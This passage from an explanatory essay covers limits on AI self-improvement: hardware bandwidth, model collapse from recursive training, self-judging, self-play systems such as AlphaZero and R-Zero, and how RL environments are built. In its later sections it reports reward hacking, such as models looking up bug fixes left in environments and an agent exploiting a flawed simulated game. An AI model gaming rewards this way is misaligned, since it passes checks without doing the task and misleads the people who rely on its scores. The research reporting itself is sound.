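Memory bandwidth is the first limit on how fast such a chip can run a single chain of reasoning. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers. To write one token, the chip has to read all 140 gigabytes of them. At its top rate of about 8 terabytes a second, this takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds. The model can therefore write at most about 57 tokens a second, however much arithmetic the chip can do.

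If the chip runs a few hundred copies of the conversation at once, it can use each parameter many times after reading it, and arithmetic replaces bandwidth as the limit. Bandwidth therefore limits the speed of one copy much more than the total output of many copies. Splitting the model over several chips speeds up the reading, but the chips then have to exchange results, and the delay in those exchanges matters more.

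Energy limits how many of these chips a laboratory can run. A hundred thousand of them draw 100 megawatts, not counting cooling, so a laboratory may have to wait for a larger power supply before it can run more. This is an economic and engineering limit and has little to do with Landauer's limit.

When an agent controls something outside itself, more bandwidth can partly compensate for longer delay, and vice versa. Touchette and Lloyd analyse chaotic systems, in which small differences grow over time. Suppose the uncertainty about a system's state doubles at every step, and no available action slows this down. A controller then needs at least one new bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. If its measurements arrive ten steps late, an initial error has grown 1,024 times by the time it acts. It can compensate by measuring ten bits more precisely, but only if there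 are no random disturbances in the meantime, because no analysis of the old measurement can reveal them. Thinking faster therefore doesn't help the controller unless its sensors also become faster or more precise.

Delays are far longer when the measurement comes from an experiment that takes weeks. The theorems count bits per action and don't specify that delay, so they set a limit on speed only when combined with a measurement of how quickly informative observations arrive and how much the agent must observe again each time. For example, an agent has to measure each patient's state separately, but it can learn a rule of chemistry once and apply it indefinitely.

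An AI system that modifies its own software is unusually well placed by these standards. It can read its own code and parameters exactly, without a sensor, and can set any of them to any value, so neither requisite variety nor the Touchette–Lloyd theorem limits such changes much. The hard part is working out which of the enormous number of possible changes would improve the system, and a perfect copy of the parameters is not enough to determine that.

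## Models trained on their own outputs

One cheap way to try to improve a model is to have it write new training data and then train the next model on that data. In early experiments, models trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models lost variety and accuracy, which researchers called model collapse. Whether collapse happens depends on what the developer does with the old data and on who or what selects the new data.

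### A bell curve fitted to itself

The simplest model that can collapse is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has only a mean (its centre) and a variance (a measure of its spread). Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw 100 numbers from the current curve.
2. Calculate their average, and their average squared distance from that average.
3. Use these as the mean and variance of the next curve, and discard the numbers.

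Step 2 is a maximum-likelihood fit, because it picks the curve that makes the 100 numbers most probable. It tends to make the variance slightly too small, since the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. With n numbers per round, the expected variance after t rounds is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

For n = 100, it shrinks by 1% a round. About 37% is left after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500.

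Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the curve still collapses. Random changes in the variance multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. After 500 corrected rounds, a typical run has less than 1% of its original variance, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average up.

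The centre of the curve also drifts at random, as in Zenil's argument about self-training. Without the correction to the variance, the drift dies out as the curve narrows. The final model produces almost the same number every time, with a root-mean-square error of one original standard deviation from the original mean.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds collapse takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers per round, the expected variance takes about 10,000 rounds to fall by 1%. They also studied a model that only learns how often each word occurs. By their formula, a word's chance of surviving 100 rounds is about 86% if it appears 100 times in the original text and about 2% if it appears once.

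These rates apply when sampling is the only source of error. Language models could collapse faster because a neural network may be unable to represent the true distribution, or its training may fail to find the best fit.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the articles, the trained model generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

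The researchers measured performance by perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original data, perplexity rose 20 to 28 points above that in later generations. When they included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, perplexity rose only slightly.

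The models generated their text with beam search, which probably made the decline steeper. Beam search follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This favours predictable text, so variety would shrink even if a model had learnt the articles perfectly.

Developers also rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models don't collapse if each one trains on the original data and the synthetic data accumulated since. They sampled from their models at random instead of always taking the most probable output.

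The bell curve shows why this works. Suppose we keep every number and fit the curve in round t to all 100t of them. The new numbers are a shrinking share of the total, and the expected variance falls by a fraction 1/(100t²) in round t. That is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. The sum of 1/t² over all rounds is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected variance falls by only about 1.6% in total, however long the process runs. The root-mean-square error of the centre never exceeds about 0.13 standard deviations.

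But the curve never improves either. After 500 rounds, it is fitted to 50,000 numbers, and only the original 100 contain any information about the true distribution. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so a model can avoid collapse by this definition without learning anything.

### Mixtures of human and synthetic data

New human data can correct the errors as well as limit them. Under Zenil's mixture formula, a constant share of real data removes the original model's errors within a few dozen rounds. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* shows that the share can even shrink towards zero, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds has no upper limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the original error, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum and leave half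 of it permanently. When samples are finite, the proof also requires the number of real examples per round to keep growing.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) tried several mixtures on GPT-2, an older language model. In one, each round used 1,000 new human documents plus a synthetic set that grew by 200 documents a round. The human share falls from 83% in the first round to 50% in the fifth and 10% in the 45th, slowly enough to meet the condition on the sum. The paper reports that perplexity can fall from round to round, so a model that trains partly on synthetic text can improve. This does not show that the synthetic documents help, because the model might have improved as much on the new human documents alone.

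Other results sound more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that mixtures of real and synthetic data are safe only while the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task, and that performance on rare subjects suffers early. According to a theorem described in *Context Collapse* (2026), even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

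Under that theorem, a small share of synthetic data can keep the error from falling below some minimum, but that minimum may be very low. Suppose 0.1% of a set of measurements come from a faulty instrument whose readings are too high by one standard deviation. The average will be too high by 0.001 standard deviations, however many measurements we take. But with fewer than about a million measurements, ordinary sampling error is larger than this, so the faulty instrument hardly matters.

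### Why selection changes the outcome

In all of these experiments, the next model imitates synthetic data that nobody has checked. Let Q be the distribution of the current model's outputs and R that of its successor. The successor's expected loss on the current model's outputs is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the outputs. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. An exact copy therefore has the lowest possible loss, and imitation alone does not train the successor to be better.

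A check on the answers changes this. Suppose a fraction a of right answers pass the check, along with a fraction b of wrong ones, and the next model reproduces the answers that passed. Then

new odds of a right answer = old odds × a / b

If the first model is right 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. The table shows how quickly different checks would improve it, provided their mistakes are random:

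| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Accuracy after one round | Rounds to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 100% | 5% | 83% | 2 |
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 4 |
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | Never |

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes such training as exploring and then selecting. Random sampling produces a variety of answers, and the verdicts add outside information about which are right. A verdict from the 60/40 check carries at most about 0.03 bits of this information, but a developer can collect thousands of verdicts.

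Selection can only choose from what the model produces, so if none of its attempts is right, even a perfect check leaves nothing to train on.

### When the model is its own judge

Many tasks have no proof checker or test suite, so a developer may ask the model to judge its own answers. In 2024, Song and colleagues proposed the generation–verification gap as a way to think about this. The gap is how much the average quality of a model's answers improves when the model uses its own judgements to choose which to keep.

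Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and, when judging its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. About 67% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 27 percentage points over the model's original accuracy. If the model trains on those answers and its judging errors are random, the next round of filtering will raise accuracy to 86%.

If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, though, the first round removes everything it can recognise as wrong. The new model produces only answers that the judge accepts, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 67%. This is a serious risk when the same model answers and judges, because a model that has learnt a false formula will use it both to write wrong answers and to approve them. The gap may also be close to zero from the start if checking is no easier than answering. For example, a model that misremembers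 someone's date of birth can't correct the mistake by consulting the same memory.

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model scores several of its own answers and learns to prefer those with higher scores. This training also changes how the model scores later answers. At best, it detects mistakes it used to miss, but its scoring standards can also drift.

Li and colleagues saw such drift in a model they trained to judge whether replies met criteria such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the criteria from the conversation, and each round of training used its own earlier judgements. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked reasonable in every round, so someone who read only the latest ones could easily have missed the change.

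The data-processing inequality, which Li and colleagues say predicts this result, implies only that the judge could not learn more about the true criteria. It would equally allow a judge that became more lenient or stayed the same. The steady move towards rejection must have had some further cause, perhaps a slight bias towards finding fault that each round reinforced. The paper describes the experiment only briefly, without naming the model or giving acceptance rates. As a simple precaution, it suggests having each new version of a judge mark the same set of answers and comparing the results.

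### Measuring what is left to learn

Wang and colleagues, whose 15-round training run peaked in round 4, looked for a warning sign that a model was running out of things to learn from its own output. They call their measure learnable information gain. In each round, they train a small separate model, with 160 million parameters, on the questions and answers from the previous round. They then measure how badly it predicts the new round's text compared with the old:

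gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

If the small model matches the previous round's distribution exactly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rounds plus the change in entropy. For example, if 90% of the previous round's solutions used algebra and 10% used geometry, and the new round is split evenly, the gain from the choice of method alone is about 1.27 bits per solution. The gain is zero if the proportions stay the same and −0.32 bits if every new solution uses algebra.

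The name is a little misleading because the measure detects novelty, not truth, so a round of new but nonsensical output would score highly. The measure works as a warning only because a model trained on its own output normally repeats itself more and more.

The main test used Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The researchers gave each version of the model eight attempts at each of 500 other problems:

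| Round | Attempts that were right | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The model lost both variety and accuracy. The trend is more informative than the absolute figures, which are hard to reconcile with the untrained model's 68% on MATH in the paper's main results.

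According to the paper's appendix, this run checked the model's answers against the known solutions. If so, the loop had a reliable external signal and was not isolated, yet the model still declined. One possible reason is that even perfectly accurate rewards strengthen the methods the model already uses most, so less common methods that also work disappear.

Wang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in five other self-training methods, some of which have the model write its own problems. They also found it with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, and in a test on short programming problems. Across the six methods, average accuracy was 39.0% after 15 rounds. Stopping once the gain had stayed near zero for two rounds would have given 46.3%, and stopping when accuracy on a separate set of problems no longer improved would have given 47.0%. The best version from each run averaged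 47.2%. The new measure is therefore slightly worse than an ordinary test for deciding when to stop, but it is useful when no test with known answers is available.

### How weak an external signal can be

According to the formula for selection, a very noisy check can still produce large gains. For example, Li and colleagues used a language model to judge whether replies followed all of a user's instructions. They tested its consistency by having it score 1,000 replies 16 times each. For only 24% of the replies, its verdict on each instruction was the same all 16 times. Training with this judge still produced a model that followed instructions well in situations it had not been trained on.

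The judge may have been better than the 24% figure suggests. If each reply had five instructions to check, all 80 verdicts would have to agree. A judge that departed from its usual verdict less than 2% of the time would reach full agreement on only about 24% of replies. The example shows that training can tolerate some inconsistency, but it probably doesn't show that training can succeed with a judge that is wrong most of the time.

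Consistent errors are much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the 60/40 check always accepts one particular wrong answer, which the model initially gives 1% of the time, compared with 20% for the right answer. Each round multiplies the ratio of this wrong answer to the right one by 1/0.6. After nine rounds, the wrong answer is about five times as common as the right one.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem while training another judge, for mathematics, code and logic. All of its examples of correct solutions came from Google's Gemini models, which write at length, and all of the incorrect ones came from MiMo, a terser model from Xiaomi. The judge learnt to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its written reasoning still appeared to be about the mathematics. Accuracy rose again once the researchers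 balanced the sources. The labels were correct, so even an error-free external signal can train a model to rely on the wrong features.

A signal can also be useful without indicating whether answers are correct. In Wang and colleagues' training method, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its own questions and treated its most common answers as correct. The researchers used the novelty measure to decide when to stop, and by then the model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to 53.6%. Adding questions from public collections, without their answers, raised the average by another 2.1 points, even though training still relied on the model's majority vote. Evidently, new questions can help a model already able to answer many of them correctly.

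Even with a perfect verifier, a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as the model improves, because the verdicts become predictable and carry little information. To keep improving, the model needs harder questions, which a person or the system itself must produce.

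## Self-play and self-made tasks under fixed rules

In self-play, a system produces its own opponents or tasks while fixed rules decide the outcome. In the simplest kind, a program plays a game against itself, so it always faces an opponent of its own strength and its practice gets harder as it improves. Self-play has produced superhuman Go and chess programs with very little outside help. Several groups are now trying to get similar results from language models that write their own problems.

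### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learnt Go with a single neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its parameters are random at first, so its early games are nonsense. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it improves by repeating a loop:

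1. Search: before each move, the program explores possible continuations 1,600 times, concentrating on moves that look promising, and counts how often it tries each one.
2. Self-play: it chooses a move according to those counts and carries on until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. Retraining: it adjusts the network to predict both the counts and the winner.

For each position, retraining reduces

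loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of z. π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The full formula also penalises large parameters.

AlphaGo Zero's search usually finds better moves than its network's first guess. Retraining makes those moves the network's new first guess, which then guides the next search. Because bad moves tend to lose games, AlphaGo Zero has some protection against growing confident in its mistakes, unlike a model that trains on its own majority vote.

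After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat the strongest earlier version 89–11. Even after this training, the larger network was much stronger with search, with an Elo rating of 5,185 compared with 3,055 without it. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means odds of about ten to one.

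AlphaZero (2018) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. In chess, it played 44 million training games in nine hours, on about 5,000 of Google's AI chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

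The rules that DeepMind gave these programs decide the winner and also serve as a perfect simulator, because a computer can use them to calculate the position after any move. The programs could therefore test moves thousands of times faster than a person.

MuZero, a 2020 successor to AlphaZero, planned its moves using a model of the game that it had learnt from experience instead of the actual rules. It still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. But MuZero played its training games under the real rules, which also determined who won. An agent can therefore learn to plan without a perfect simulator, provided that its environment keeps giving it accurate results.

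### Problems of middling difficulty

Mathematics and programming have no natural opponent, so researchers give a language model two roles. The proposer writes a problem, and the solver attempts it several times. The solver gets a reward for right answers. The proposer gets a reward for problems that the solver sometimes but not always gets right, because the model learns nothing from pass-or-fail rewards when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

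Three systems use this arrangement but check answers differently. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) checks them with a Python interpreter. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) treats the solver's most common answer as correct. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025), the proposer takes both the question and the answer from a document that the solver cannot see.

Their rewards for the proposer also differ:

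| Share of attempts that match the accepted answer | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Zhao and colleagues write that they want moderately difficult problems, but Absolute Zero's reward for a problem is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if every attempt fails. The reward is therefore highest for problems the solver rarely gets right. Liu and colleagues compared rewards in their own system and got an average score of 40.7% with Absolute Zero's, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with their own. The latter two favor problems with a success rate near one half, which seems to work better than favoring the hardest solvable problems.

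### A program interpreter as judge

In Absolute Zero, every problem concerns a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3. The solver may have to work out that an input of 5 gives 13, find an input that gives 13, or write the program after seeing that 1 gives 5 and 2 gives 7. When the solver writes the program, the system tests it on examples the solver has not seen, so a program that only stores the given answers will fail.

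The proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own problem, because the interpreter finds it by running the program. The interpreter can also accept an answer the proposer didn't think of. For example, if the program squares a number and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct inputs. Before accepting a problem, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice.

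The system started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, in this system raised its average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it practised only on programs.

Zhao and colleagues point out that Absolute Zero outscored models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. The best of those models scored 48.6%, but it started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, while the Absolute Zero model that beat it started from the coding version. When Absolute Zero started from the ordinary version, it reached about 46.8%. It also gained less than training on human-written problems did when both started from Llama-3.1-8B. In these tests, self-made problems were therefore a good substitute for human-written ones, but not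 always better.

"Zero data" also refers only to this stage of training. The starting models had already learnt from a vast amount of human text and code, which probably gave them much of their mathematical ability. Larger models gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On problems similar to its own practice, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the others kept improving.

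### Without an outside judge

R-Zero is an isolated loop by the definition used here, because it has no interpreter or other outside check on its answers. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, and another answers each problem ten times. If the most common answer appears three to seven times, the problem goes into the training set with that answer as its label. The copy that writes the problems loses reward for repeating itself.

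On Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, the average mathematics score started at 42.6%. Huang and colleagues also tried having a single model both write and answer the problems:

| Round | Two models: score | Two models: labels correct | One model: score | One model: labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71% | 47.3% | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56% | 47.0% | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 49% | 45.6% | 33% |
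| 4 | 46.5% | 42% | 43.9% | 34% |

According to the scores on the *R-Zero* project page, about 84% of the gain over the first three rounds came in the first round. Performance fell sharply after the third. This is roughly what one would expect from sharpening. As the problems got harder, the most common answer was more often wrong.

The percentages of correct labels are uncertain because another language model, Google's Gemini, judged whether the labels were correct. A separate check used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge 200 filtered problems per round. Accuracy was higher in that check but also fell, from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

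Bad labels may not fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that model collapse also contributed. Their one-model version got worse sooner, perhaps because a model is overconfident in its answers to problems it wrote.

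The early gains from an isolated loop can still help a model learn more from an external signal later. A model trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on the labelled problems.

### Documents as an outside source

SPICE draws its problems from 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question and extracts the answer. The solver answers without seeing the passage, so the proposer can ask about things that neither role could have worked out alone.

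One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and explains that they look equally large during an eclipse. Early in training, the proposer's question was what the Moon's diameter is. Later, its question was how far an alien planet must be from its star for a moon of a given size and distance to cover the star exactly. The passage contained the answer, but the solver had to reason about angles to find it.

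Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and averaged the scores over 11 mathematics and general-reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 35.8% | 43.0% | 20.5% |
| R-Zero | 39.5% | 46.3% | 29.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7% | 46.5% | 29.4% |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model | 43.0% | 45.6% | 28.2% |
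| SPICE | 44.9% | 48.7% | 32.4% |

SPICE scored best each time, even against questions from a much larger model, which did not adapt them to the solver as SPICE's proposer did. When the researchers tested later proposers on a solver frozen at an early stage, the solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they tested later solvers against an early proposer, the success rate rose from 55% to 85%.

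Liu and colleagues also ran SPICE without documents. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 35.8% to 40.7%, compared with 43.9% with documents in the same experiment. The documents clearly helped, but self-play without them still produced about 60% of the gain. Changing the proposer's reward had as large an effect as removing the documents. A longer run might show a larger benefit from documents, since R-Zero's gains reversed only in the fourth round.

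More recent systems replace the fixed collection with live sources. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives both the proposer and the solver a search engine and trains the proposer to write questions that take several searches to answer. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) checks that the pages the proposer found are enough to answer its question. *WIST* (2026) explores the open web through a growing tree of topics and returns to those where the solver is learning most. Across four base models, it typically did better than self-play without outside sources or with a fixed collection.

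Documents and web pages can be wrong. If a page gives a false date for a battle, a check against that page will reward the false date every time. A Python interpreter doesn't have this problem, but it can only check answers to questions about what programs do.

### When a perfect judge is not enough

*CS224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford, trained a proposer for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Although a simple program could check every answer, the proposer came to set puzzles of a single, high difficulty, and the solver got steadily worse. The solver averaged 40.5%, while one trained on a fixed set of puzzles averaged 59.0%. The project used only a weak reward for variety.

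This is a small experiment, but Chen and colleagues describe similar failures elsewhere. They say self-play keeps working only if the developer controls which problems enter the training set and ties the reward to something real. They also cite work on code where a model's success rate rose, then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, despite a reliable pass-or-fail test. AlphaZero largely avoided the difficulty of choosing problems because every game began from the same legal starting position and the opponent's moves produced the later positions.

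### Formal mathematics

Formal mathematics comes closest to a board game, because a computer can check every step of a proof. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof in a precise form, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program can check as many proofs as a system produces, including ones no person has read. Chen and colleagues rank such checkers above all other judges because a system can train against one indefinitely without getting a false proof accepted.

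DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's combination of search and learning to the Lean proof checker. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, write that it was first given about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with the checker, or about 1,000 for each human-made proof.

However, AlphaProof also relied on people for its problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm to training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

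At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof received modest outside input, in the form of problems that people had translated into Lean by hand, but it used a lot of computation. It took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

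Other systems write more of the problems themselves. STP, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, trains one model both to propose conjectures and to prove them. As conjecturer, the model is rewarded for statements that it can only sometimes prove. STP proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, about twice the previous best.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI Progress in Mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The collection is good evidence that AI systems can now produce more mathematics than people can easily check by hand, which makes automatic checking more valuable. It is weaker evidence about self-play, because finished proofs don't show how the model learnt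 to find them.

A Lean proof also guarantees only the formal statement. If someone translates "every even number greater than 2" as "some even number greater than 2", the checker may accept a correct proof of a trivial claim. The checker does not measure a theorem's importance either. A system that earned a point for each new theorem could collect points forever by proving sums such as 12,345 + 67,890 = 80,235. STP's reward for difficulty rules out that strategy, but a statement can be hard to prove and still interest no one.

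### Does the environment limit the skill?

The rules of noughts and crosses clearly limit how much a program can improve through self-play. The game has only a few thousand possible positions, so the program soon learns to draw every time, and more practice cannot make it stronger. Perfect play is also the limit in Go, but it is so far off that AlphaGo Zero was still improving after 29 million games. A short set of rules can therefore support a great deal of learning.

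Even in a rich game, self-play may miss part of what there is to learn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman program that had learnt mainly by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games. It let KataGo form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo failed to defend. Good human players can learn to use the same trick. The rules of Go contained everything KataGo needed to avoid this, but KataGo had not learnt to do so from its practice games.

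What a learner practises on also affects which skills improve. With only mathematical documents, SPICE raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average by about 13 points in mathematics but only 2 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it gained about 4 points in mathematics and 9 in general reasoning. Skills carried over in both cases, though not very far. The problems in Absolute Zero have no fixed limit because Python can express any computation, but practice on programs cannot supply new facts about the outside world.

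### Environments that grow

Open-ended learning aims to avoid a fixed limit by producing new environments as agents improve. An early example is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, regularly alters the courses, and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also tests walkers on each other's courses. One walker had learnt to shuffle across flat ground on one knee. After moving to a course with stumps, it learnt to stand up, and it then walked better on flat ground too.

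POET solved courses that the researchers could not solve by training a walker on them directly. But its courses contained only a few kinds of feature, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so walkers could never need more skills than those features required. A 2020 version used a small neural network to draw the terrain, which allowed far more varied shapes, but the walkers still learnt only to walk.

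Agents in DeepMind's XLand (2021) moved around three-dimensional worlds and pursued goals such as putting a purple sphere near a yellow pyramid, sometimes against other agents. In the final stage of training, each agent played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The agents could then make progress at unfamiliar games, including hide and seek and capture the flag, often by trying things until something worked. But all of the games were built from the same few shapes, colours and relations, so they were less varied than one might expect from their number.

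A language model can write environments with fewer such restrictions. In *Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments*, one model acts both as a designer that writes environments as programs and as an agent that tries to solve them. The designer is rewarded for environments at the edge of the agent's ability. In principle, the rules can therefore change as the agent learns. However, the designer can only write environments it can describe in code, and an environment that is hard for the agent may be irrelevant to any real task.

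Other systems generate worlds as video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a scene that a user or an AI agent can explore for a few minutes. The model learns from recordings how scenes usually change, so nobody programs their physics. By the data-processing inequality, an agent that practises there can learn no more about real physics than the recordings and the model's other sources contained. The agent may still turn that information into a skill, such as finding its way around a building.

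An agent can also learn to exploit a generated world's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, but it was useless in the real game. Making the imitation more random prevented this exploit, and the agent then did well in the real game. The researchers needed the real game to find out that the earlier skill did not transfer.

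### Learning from the world itself

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI has learned most of what it can from human text and that future agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They expect an agent to keep learning for months or years and to get its rewards from measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. If a person grades a cake recipe just by reading it, the agent cannot discover a better recipe that the person fails to appreciate, but it can if someone bakes and eats the cake.

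This is an argument about where AI should go, and its best evidence comes from games and formal mathematics, where experience is easy to generate and rewards are exact. The cake example shows a real weakness of learning from human judgement, but an agent that needs rewards from the real world depends more on its surroundings than AlphaZero did. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* makes the useful point that a system can work without human help and still be open to correction by instruments, experiments or independent checks.

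AlphaZero played more than 1,000 chess games a second, whereas a cake takes an hour to bake and a student may take a term to prepare for an exam. Measurements can also be misleading, since an agent rewarded for keeping its user's heart rate low might tell the user to stop exercising. Someone therefore has to choose the measurements, connect the agent to them and make sure a better score means a better result.

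## Where practice environments and tests come from

AlphaZero could practise chess using only the rules of the game, but there is no equivalent set of rules for judging whether an accountant has done a good job. A developer who wants a language model to learn office work must first build somewhere for it to practise. The industry calls a simulated workplace or task with an automatic score a reinforcement learning (RL) environment. Laboratories buy many of these environments from other companies, so the supply affects how fast their models improve. If AI systems could build good environments alone, laboratories would depend much less on these suppliers.

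### Building an environment

A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks. A world is the collection of messages, documents and spreadsheets that a real company would have. Apps are working copies of programs such as Salesforce, which companies use to track customers. Each task combines an instruction with a verifier.

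ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article about the trade in training data, gives the example of a developer whose model makes poor slides. The work might go as follows:

1. A specialist company builds a copy of PowerPoint that a model can operate.
2. It pays management consultants and designers to write a marking scheme for a good set of slides.
3. The model attempts each task many times, and a grader scores the results against the scheme.
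4. Training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

The grader can be another language model, so the standard comes from people even if no person marks the slides.

For programming tasks, the company may buy another firm's code, along with the record of its bugs and how engineers fixed them. It restores the code to its state before a fix and asks the model to repair the bug. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

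Reliable scores are hard to write. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. The respondents' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. For example, a model can look up the fix for a bug if the builder leaves later versions of the code in the environment. Builders usually need many rounds of checking to remove such shortcuts.

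The task must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. At 2.5%, the chance of at least one success is only 18% in a group of eight attempts, but 80% in a group of 64. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. The faster a model improves, therefore, the sooner it runs out of useful tasks.

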